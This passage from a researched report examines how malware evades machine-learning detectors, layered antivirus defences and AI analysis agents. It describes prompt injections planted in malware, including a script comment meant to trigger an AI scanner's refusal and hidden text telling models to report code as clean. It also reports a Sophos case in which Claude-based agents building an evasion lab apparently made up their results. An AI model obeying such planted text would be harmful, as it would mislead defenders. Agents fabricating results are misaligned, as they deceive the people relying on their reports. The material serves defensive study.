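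A vendor might instead detect the packing and then unpack the file. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) describes a model that recognised 99% of packed programs in a test with an unfamiliar packer, where an older tool did much worse. But up to half of harmless programs are also packed, so packing alone is weak evidence of malware. The vendor still has to recover the contents, and many tools can do that only after identifying the packer correctly. According to *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026), mistakes at this step leave files packed and make it harder for a classifier to tell different kinds of malware apart.

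### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2023 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, is the best-known statement of the case against adversarial research. Its six authors include Anderson, who led the work on Gym-malware, and Roundy, who worked on the Symantec study of files that exist on only one machine, so the criticism comes from within the field.

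A gradient measures how much the classifier's score would change if each input changed slightly. An attacker can use it to make the change that lowers the score most, then compute the gradient again and repeat. Many attacks in research papers work this way, but they need white-box access or a close stand-in model, and criminals rarely have the parameters of a commercial detector.

The main evidence is that researchers from industry and academia could not identify any attacker who computes gradients to build real attacks, as summarised in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same researchers on systems that watch network traffic for break-ins. It finds no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to avoid detection by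 these systems, and it reports the researchers' view that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the model or any chance to query it.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that attackers rarely use gradient-based methods, because nobody investigates a file that raises no alarm. Even if an analyst later finds the file, it will contain some odd extra bytes and no record of how the attacker chose them. The claim is still plausible, because a criminal who can repack malware in seconds has little reason to use them.

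But the argument applies to only part of the research. None of the attacks that got a third or more of their samples past installed products needed gradients from those products, and choosing changes at random did nearly as well as MAB-Malware's learned search. So attackers are carrying out a black-box attack, whatever they call it, when they alter a file, scan it with an installed product and try again if the product flags it.

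*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar reply about a detector in commercial use. An attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best, which is otherwise nearly the same procedure as the gradient attack. Random search takes more attempts, so the slogan is partly a claim about how much effort an attack takes. It is weakest where the attacker can scan without limit, as anyone can with a free copy of a product on a machine they control.

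### Do criminals attack the learning component?

There are few well-documented cases of criminals altering malware with a classifier in mind. Aghakhani and colleagues mention the Zeus malware family, whose authors inserted selected bytes to keep the file's entropy low. Entropy measures how random data looks, and a high value suggests compression or encryption, so scanners use it as a sign of packing. Like researchers, the Zeus authors added harmless-looking material to a malicious file to change a statistic. However, they were targeting a simple rule about randomness, and Aghakhani and colleagues don't name a product that the change fooled. The Cylance bypass did fool a product, but researchers carried it out. "Good word" attacks are much better documented for email spam than for program files.

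There is more evidence about language models. Some security tools now extract the text from a suspicious file and ask a language model what the file does or whether it is malicious. The model receives the analyst's question together with the file's contents, so it can treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes an attack on a target in Ukraine in which UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, put a request for help with building a nuclear weapon in a comment in a malicious script. The comment has no effect when the script runs. The attackers apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse to answer, as its safety rules require, and stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET describes this as an attempt and names no product that it fooled. Whether it could work depends on what the scanner does after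 a refusal. If a refusal sends the file to a human analyst or another check, the comment makes the script more conspicuous.

ESET also lists attempts in packages of code that programmers download from public collections. In one package, a hidden message told any model reading it to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. Another repeated one sentence tens of thousands of times to reach the limit on how much text a model can read at once. The descriptions don't establish that any commercial scanner passed the packages as a result. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, ESET executive Juraj Janosik used the case to argue against relying on AI analysis alone.

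*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's threat research group Talos, is the broadest survey. It covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest is a simple script with a comment telling AI systems that the script is harmless and only calculates prime numbers, which it doesn't do. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

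According to Fetterman, the best of these techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That would be a serious failure rate for a tool that decided the verdict alone, but it doesn't show that malware got past any product in use. The security vendor xorlab reports that early samples achieved no meaningful evasion, though one project called Whisper did fool specific AI-based analysis systems. xorlab also says that no single text works on every model.

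Fetterman also argues that defenders can always find such text, because it has to be readable for the model to act on it. An ordinary signature would have caught all ten scripts that contained the same comment. It would miss a reworded version, and rewording a sentence is easier than rewriting a program.

These findings suggest that criminals can adopt researchers' methods quickly. Talos traced one piece of text meant to suppress an AI sandbox's analysis to a named instructor who teaches simulated attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), the text turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed criminal use. A vendor that waited for the method to become common would have had about a year to respond. Attacks on classifiers may spread more slowly, because altering a PE file without breaking it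 is much harder than adding a sentence to a script.

### When trial and error becomes cheap

The hypothesis that these methods are a present threat depends on how much effort they take. If altering malware to get past a product takes a specialist several days, most criminals will buy a crypter instead. In June 2026, the security vendor Sophos described an attacker linked to ransomware who was trying to automate the work.

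Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* describes how the actor built a laboratory of virtual machines to test malicious files against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. (EDR, endpoint detection and response, is software that watches a company's machines for attacks.) One machine had no such product, as a control. An agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.5 coordinated several other AI agents, which read published security research, picked out techniques, prepared the test machines, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. A separate tool produced the test files and offered nearly 80 modules for disguising them.

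According to the laboratory's documents, the modules kept improving during testing. Sophos found that the available test data did not support this, and its best guess is that the agents partly made up their results. The case therefore doesn't show that any of the three products was fooled. According to *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds*, people also reviewed and approved every step, so the work still needed human labour.

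Still, the research papers describe the same procedure of altering a file, testing it against the real product, and using the result to choose the next change. The actor also relied on published research, which makes it harder to argue that criminals ignore researchers' work.

A low success rate per attempt matters less as attempts get cheaper. If each altered file gets past a product with probability s, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n files succeeds is

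1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Mott (2025) reported on a security researcher who spent three months training an open language model to write malware that could evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. The model succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a general model from Anthropic. At 8%, an attacker needs 12 or 13 attempts on average to succeed. The chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 92% at that rate and 26% at a 1% rate. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but files from one model tend to resemble each other and a rule that catches one may catch many, so the attacker's real chances are probably worse. The attacker also has to know which file succeeded, which is why the Sophos actor needed a laboratory and why false reports from the agents would be so damaging to the project.

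Testing malware against an antivirus product can also expose the attacker. Sophos began its investigation after a machine in a customer's environment raised alerts about malicious files from a testing directory. Attackers can reduce this risk by disconnecting the product from its vendor's servers, but the test then omits the checks that the vendor runs in the cloud.

Cheaper testing could lead attackers to alter a larger share of their malware, and Raff and colleagues' test of whether a robust model is worth using depends on that share. A vendor that sensibly rejected such a model a few years ago might now accept it, even if the model raises just as many false alarms.

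So far there is little sign of a surge. Sophos reviewed 86 customer cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that its staff had tagged for AI involvement, and confirmed 34 as real adversarial use of AI. It added four cases from other investigations, including one of AI-assisted detection evasion that probably involves this same laboratory. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that only 12 of the 405 AI-linked samples Unit 42 studied had reached machines in real use. Palo Alto Networks' own products classified all seven builds of the ransomware mentioned earlier as malware.

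These counts come from vendors, who can count only the malware that someone has noticed. A vendor's figures are most likely to miss the files that an attacker tuned until its product accepted them. The small numbers are reasonable evidence that AI has not yet flooded customers with successful malware, but they can't show how often a well-tested file gets through.

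## Do cloud and behavioural checks stop what the file scan misses?

An altered program that passes the file scan still has to run before it can harm anyone. By then the antivirus product may have sent the file to the vendor's servers, and the product will monitor the program's behaviour as it runs. The third hypothesis in the MAB-Malware paper is that static evasion matters little because these later checks catch the malware. That depends on whether the later checks miss the same files as the static scanner.

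### How the layers combine

Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the shares of malware that the static scanner, the cloud checks and behavioural detection each miss. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Suppose the static, cloud and behavioural layers have made-up miss rates of 40%, 25% and 10%. If they fail independently, 1% of malicious files get past all three, or 10 in 1,000. If they don't, m₂ has to be the cloud's miss rate on files that the static scanner missed, and m₃ has to be the behavioural miss rate on files that both missed. These rates can be much higher than the layers' miss rates on all malicious files.

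Suppose 800 of the 1,000 files are routine variants of known malware, and the other 200 come from attackers who tested them against the whole product first. Within each group, the layers still fail independently.

| Files | Number | Static scanner misses | Cloud misses | Behavioural detection misses | Past all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine variants | 800 | 240 | 100 | 20 | about 1 |
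| Well-tested malware | 200 | 160 | 150 | 80 | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 250 | 100 | about 49 |

Each layer has the same overall miss rate as before, but about five times as many files get through. If the layers' misses overlapped as much as possible, 100 files would get through.

The layers of a real product can fail together for several reasons. A new file is unknown to all of them, and the cloud models may use many of the same features as the model on the device. Disconnecting the device from the network removes the cloud checks. An attacker can also cause a joint failure deliberately, by altering a file until every layer misses it.

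The usual alterations don't change how the program behaves. Adding a section to ransomware, for example, doesn't affect which files it encrypts, so behavioural detection should work as well on the altered copy as on the original. The user still loses the protection of the file scan, so the chance of infection rises from zero to the share of such malware that the later layers miss.

### Thirty ransomware samples

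In *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Examples for Interpreting Malware Classifiers* (2020), the first version of the MAB-Malware paper, Song, Li and colleagues tested this on four commercial products. They had evaded these products' static scanners 24% to 42% of the time. They altered 30 ransomware samples, placed a decoy picture and document on the desktop of a virtual machine, and ran the samples with the network off. They counted the ransomware as having worked if a decoy changed or a ransom note appeared.

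Three products blocked every sample. The fourth let all 30 samples encrypt the files, though it showed an alert for four of the samples. When the researchers reconnected the machine to the internet and repeated the test, that product detected all 30. Its development team told them that the company relies heavily on the cloud because malware authors can easily reverse-engineer a product that works offline.

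The later version of the paper covers three products and reports the same outcome, in which one product missed all 30 samples offline and detected them all online. The two versions probably describe the same experiment, so they don't confirm each other. The researchers call the test preliminary.

With only 30 samples, a product that missed 5% of ransomware would still block them all about one time in five. Ransomware is also an easy case for behavioural detection because it overwrites many files quickly, whereas a program that copies a few saved passwords does much less that looks unusual. Most vendors also already knew the original samples.

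The test also lacks a control, because Song and colleagues did not run the original ransomware with the static scanner switched off. The fourth product might have let the unaltered samples encrypt files too. If so, its offline users depended entirely on the static scanner, which the researchers had evaded for about 35% of the malware it detected. The paper also doesn't establish whether the online result came from the cloud recognising the files before they ran or recognising what they did. The altered files still got past another product's static scanner when it was online.

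Antivirus products did worse in another offline experiment. For *Evasive Windows Malware* (2020), Herzog, Viet Triem Tong and colleagues wrote their own ransomware, so no vendor had seen it. They updated seven popular products, set them to a high detection mode and disconnected the machines. No product flagged the file in a scan. When it ran and encrypted, compressed or hid the user's documents, six did nothing. The seventh, from K7 Computing, stopped it after it had changed some of the files.

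Windows Defender and Avast did stop it when the researchers switched on an optional feature that guards a chosen folder. Herzog and colleagues took the overall result as a sign that products still rely heavily on signatures. But the missing cloud connection could explain the result just as well, because vendors that keep their best detection on their own servers would fail this test even if their products work well online.

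### Whole products on 100,000 files

The US Navy paid for a much larger test. Bridges, Weber and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tested eight commercial detectors on 100,000 files, half of them malicious (*AI ATAC 1*, 2023). For each file and detector, they started a fresh Windows virtual machine, delivered the file, and waited about 90 seconds for the detector to scan it. Then they opened the file and waited about 90 seconds more. Testing each detector took about 15 hours, with some 2,000 machines running at once. The researchers agreed not to name the products.

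Four of the eight detectors were machine-learning products that run on the user's machine, and two were signature-based products used as baselines. The other two were a network detector, which runs files in its own virtual environments, and a stand-alone classifier. About 1,000 of the malicious files were Windows programs that nobody had seen before. The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught.

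| Detector | All malware | Publicly known Windows programs | Never-before-seen Windows programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, tool 1 | 45% | 81% | 46% |
| Machine learning, tool 2 | 47% | 88% | 40% |
| Machine learning, tool 3 | 51% | 60% | 38% |
| Machine learning, tool 4 | 46% | 71% | 28% |
| Signatures, baseline 1 | 49% | 68% | 4% |
| Signatures, baseline 2 | 65% | 77% | 4% |
| Network detector | 79% | 91% | 59% |
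| Stand-alone classifier | 60% | 94% | 60% |

The six products on the user's machine rarely raised false alarms. Their precision (the share of alarms that were real) implies a false-positive rate of roughly 0.01% to 0.4%.

The first column understates how well the products detect malicious Windows programs. Tool 1 caught 79% of those and about a third of the malicious archives, but no malicious web pages, PDFs or Office documents, which it apparently doesn't examine.

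The last column matters most for the layered-defence hypothesis because a never-before-seen file, like an altered one, has a hash that is on no blocklist. The researchers ran these files, so any behavioural detection in the products could have caught them, but the signature-based products still missed 96%.

However, the test conditions put the later layers at a disadvantage. The machines had no internet connection, so cloud checks couldn't run. The researchers also made little effort to ensure that the malware ran properly, and a lot of malware does nothing in an unsuitable environment or without the right input, which leaves a behavioural detector with nothing to detect. Five of the six products also made at least half of their detections before the file ran, so the figures mostly measure the file scan.

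A rough check suggests that the detectors tend to miss the same files. If they failed independently, multiplying their miss rates would give the share of files that got past all of them. For the never-before-seen files, that calculation gives about 2%, but 23% got past all eight detectors. For the publicly known Windows malware, it gives fewer than one in 800,000, but the actual share was 2%. Some of these shared misses may be harmless files mislabelled as malware, which the researchers didn't check for, and the detectors are products from different vendors, not layers of one product. Even so, an overlap this large makes it risky to multiply the miss rates of layers that one vendor built from the same data.

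Bridges and colleagues then simulated what each product would cost one machine in a year, counting infections, false alarms and computing time. The signature-based baseline 2 cost the least, although it caught almost no new malware, because new malware was rare and they capped the cost of an infection at $1,000. The machine-learning products became cheaper than baseline 2 only when the researchers assumed that 1% of malware was new and that each new piece could do about $35,500 of damage. They acknowledge that damage is very hard to estimate. Still, the result gives customers a plausible reason, unrelated to false alarms, to be satisfied with signatures.

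### What the testing laboratories can add

Testing laboratories report far better results. According to Bridges and colleagues, AV-TEST gave 17 of 20 products full marks in April 2022 and put the industry average on new malware at 99.8%. SE Labs reported accuracy above 99% for about ten products in most of its tests that year. The 2026 business test by AV-Comparatives gave similar scores.

Bridges and colleagues think such samples are too easy to show differences between products. Their test was probably too hard in one respect, because customers normally have an internet connection.

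Laboratory scores are good evidence that a complete product stops nearly all the malware now in circulation. But they don't measure each layer separately, so a product with a fragile static scanner and strong behavioural detection can score the same as one with the strengths reversed. The test sets also lack altered files that no criminal has released.

A direct test would take files that evaded a product's static scanner and run them on that product, online and offline. It would also run the original files with the static scanner off, to see whether the alterations affected the later layers. Song and colleagues did part of this with their 30 samples.

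### Can malware disguise its behaviour too?

Behavioural detectors that use machine learning often read the sequence of API calls, the requests a program makes to Windows, such as to open a file or start a process. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) attacked two research models of this kind by making malware issue extra, harmless calls.

The attack only adds calls, because removing one might break the malware. It runs the sample several times in a sandbox and records the calls. It then uses the model's gradients to choose which calls to add, and where, to lower the malware score most. Finally, it patches the program to make those calls and runs it again to check that the new behaviour evades the model.

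This last step is hard because the same malware rarely behaves identically twice. Timing, network conditions and other running programs change the sequence, so a disguise computed for one run may fail in the next. Attacks on static scanners don't face this problem, since the file is the same every time. The researchers planned for several recorded runs at once, which usually worked better than planning for only the longest. About 89% of the altered samples kept their original behaviour. The researchers regard that as a lower limit, since natural variation between runs can make a working program look broken.

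| Setting | Access to the target model | Runs that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| Best case, few calls available and few added | Full | 99% (72 of 73 runs) |
| Widest setting, up to 120% more calls | Full | 57–65% |
| Attack prepared on a different model | None | 47–63% |

The 99% figure in the paper's abstract may be based on as few as 15 malware samples, with five runs per sample. In the widest setting, full access brought only a slightly higher success rate than no access, but the comparison is rough because the attacks used different models and thresholds. "No access" also slightly overstates the attacker's ignorance, since the attacker had a similar model to practise on and knew that the target used API calls as input.

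The no-access test has a more serious weakness, which is the target model's high false-positive rate. Digregorio and colleagues first set the model to the recommended rate of 0.1%, but it then failed to detect the original malware properly, so they used thresholds with rates between 10% and 32.5%. Even the lowest of these is 200 times what Virus Bulletin allows a static scanner. No vendor could sell such a detector, so evading it is weak evidence that an attack would evade a commercial product.

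They tested no commercial product. A product can also react to malware's effects, such as hundreds of documents turning into unreadable data, and extra API calls would not hide those. But real attackers can do without a model by testing malware on the live product, as the actor that Sophos described was trying to do.

### False alarms add up across layers

If any layer can block a program by itself, the miss rates multiply (at best) but the false-positive rates add up. With false-positive rates f₁, f₂ and f₃, the whole product's rate is at most

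f₁ + f₂ + f₃

and close to it when the layers flag different harmless files. As in the combined detector that Incer and colleagues built, each layer therefore needs a stricter threshold than it would have alone.

The network detector in AI ATAC 1 caught far more malware than most of the other products. Its precision was 99.4%, but in a test where half of the files were malicious. The researchers estimate that only 1.16% of the files a machine encounters are malicious. At that share, the detector's false-positive rate, which works out at about 0.5%, would make about 36% of its alarms false.

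Harmless programs also do things that malware does. Backup tools read and compress every document, and encryption tools make files unreadable. In the experiment by Herzog and colleagues, K7's product noticed the ransomware while it was running, but it also flagged Windows Photos for rotating an image. Windows Defender blocked a file that someone was saving from a drawing program. Such mistakes may be one reason why users had to switch on folder protection themselves. They can also be more disruptive than a scanner's false alarm, because they interrupt a program while someone is using it.

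The false-positive trade-off therefore affects the later layers too. A vendor that relaxes its static scanner because it expects behavioural detection to catch the rest is relying on a layer that must also limit false alarms.

### What remains exposed

The ransomware tests suggest that machines without an internet connection are the most exposed. Some customers disconnect machines on purpose, for example in factories. Song and colleagues point out that an attacker may also be able to cut a machine off or bring malware in on a USB stick, and they argue that products should protect users offline too. But moving detection to the cloud makes a product harder to evade on most customers' machines, while weakening protection on disconnected ones.

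A mail gateway that checks attachments, or a server that checks uploads, has no behaviour to observe unless it runs files in a sandbox. Without one, its miss rate is the static evasion rate. The recipient's own antivirus product may still stop the file, but if it uses the same vendor's static scanner as the gateway, an altered file that passes one will probably pass the other.

Behavioural detection also comes late by design. In AI ATAC 1, the signature-based product that waited for a file to run took a median of about nine seconds to detect it. With ransomware, that delay may mean some lost documents, as in K7's case. A password stealer may need only to read the passwords once and send them off, and stopping it afterwards doesn't undo the theft. The network detector was much slower, with a median of 4.3 minutes from the file's arrival to the alert in an earlier study, and it can't quarantine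 the file immediately.

Late detection also costs money, even when it succeeds. Bridges and colleagues assumed that a file blocked before it runs needs no human attention, but that one detected afterwards takes half an hour to examine the alert and two hours to clean up, which costs about $175. For a company with thousands of machines, a weaker static scanner that pushed more detections into the later layers would add noticeably to this cost.

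### AI agents as a further layer

Vendors have begun to add systems that investigate a file the way a human analyst would. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (August 2025) describes an AI agent that combines language models with tools for taking programs apart. In tests on public datasets of Windows drivers, the small programs that let Windows work with hardware, 98% of the files it flagged were malicious (precision), and it found 83% of the malicious ones (recall). According to Microsoft, the agent was also the first reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, to build a strong enough case against a sample from a sophisticated hacking group to justify blocking it automatically.

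ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent that can detect and reverse engineer* describes a harder test on about 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had not classified and that experts would normally have to review. TechRepublic's *Project Ire* gives a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.26, and quotes Microsoft's description of the performance as "moderate". TechRadar's *Microsoft's new AI security tool can spot malware early* adds a false-positive rate of 4%. These figures imply that about 2,200 of the files were malicious, and that the agent found about 580 of them and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless files.

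The agent missed 17% of the malicious drivers but 74% of the malware that the other systems had left over. The file types differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but correlated failures would produce a gap like this. The files that reach the last layer were hard for every earlier layer to classify, so recall measured on ordinary malware greatly overstates how many of them the last layer will catch.

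The agent's false-positive rate also makes it suitable only as a last step for a small set of doubtful files. Among the unclassified files, 89% of its alarms were correct. If it had the same error rates on ordinary files, of which perhaps one in 1,000 is malicious, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. TechRepublic reports that Microsoft planned to use the agent in Defender under the name Binary Analyzer and eventually to have it detect new malware directly in memory. Language models have improved a lot since these tests, so the figures are probably out of date.

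Such agents are also slow. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* reported in July 2026 on a paper about the difficulties of using generative AI for static analysis. In one demonstration, a group of agents took 46 minutes to analyse one fairly small sample with no serious defences. At that speed, analysing the 680,000 new files that VirusTotal was receiving each day in 2020 would require about 21,700 such groups working around the clock.

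The paper also raises objections besides cost. A single program can exceed 40 GB, and malware authors pad files to slow inspection. Current models work best when related information is close together, but a program can jump between distant parts of a file. Success with coding assistants doesn't carry over, because an assistant can run its code against tests and nobody is trying to deceive it. A trained analyst may need hours to weeks to confirm a malware verdict.

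Human review may not catch the agents' mistakes. Help Net Security mentions a study in which security professionals with generative AI did no better than beginners without it and struggled to notice the tool's errors. It also cites research that found that teaching people about automation bias, or trusting a machine's answer too readily, doesn't remove it. An agent that explains its verdict still saves an analyst time on each alert, and Project Ire writes a report on every suspicious file. But an analyst who accepts a wrong report repeats the agent's mistake, and attackers have already begun planting text in malware to mislead such systems.
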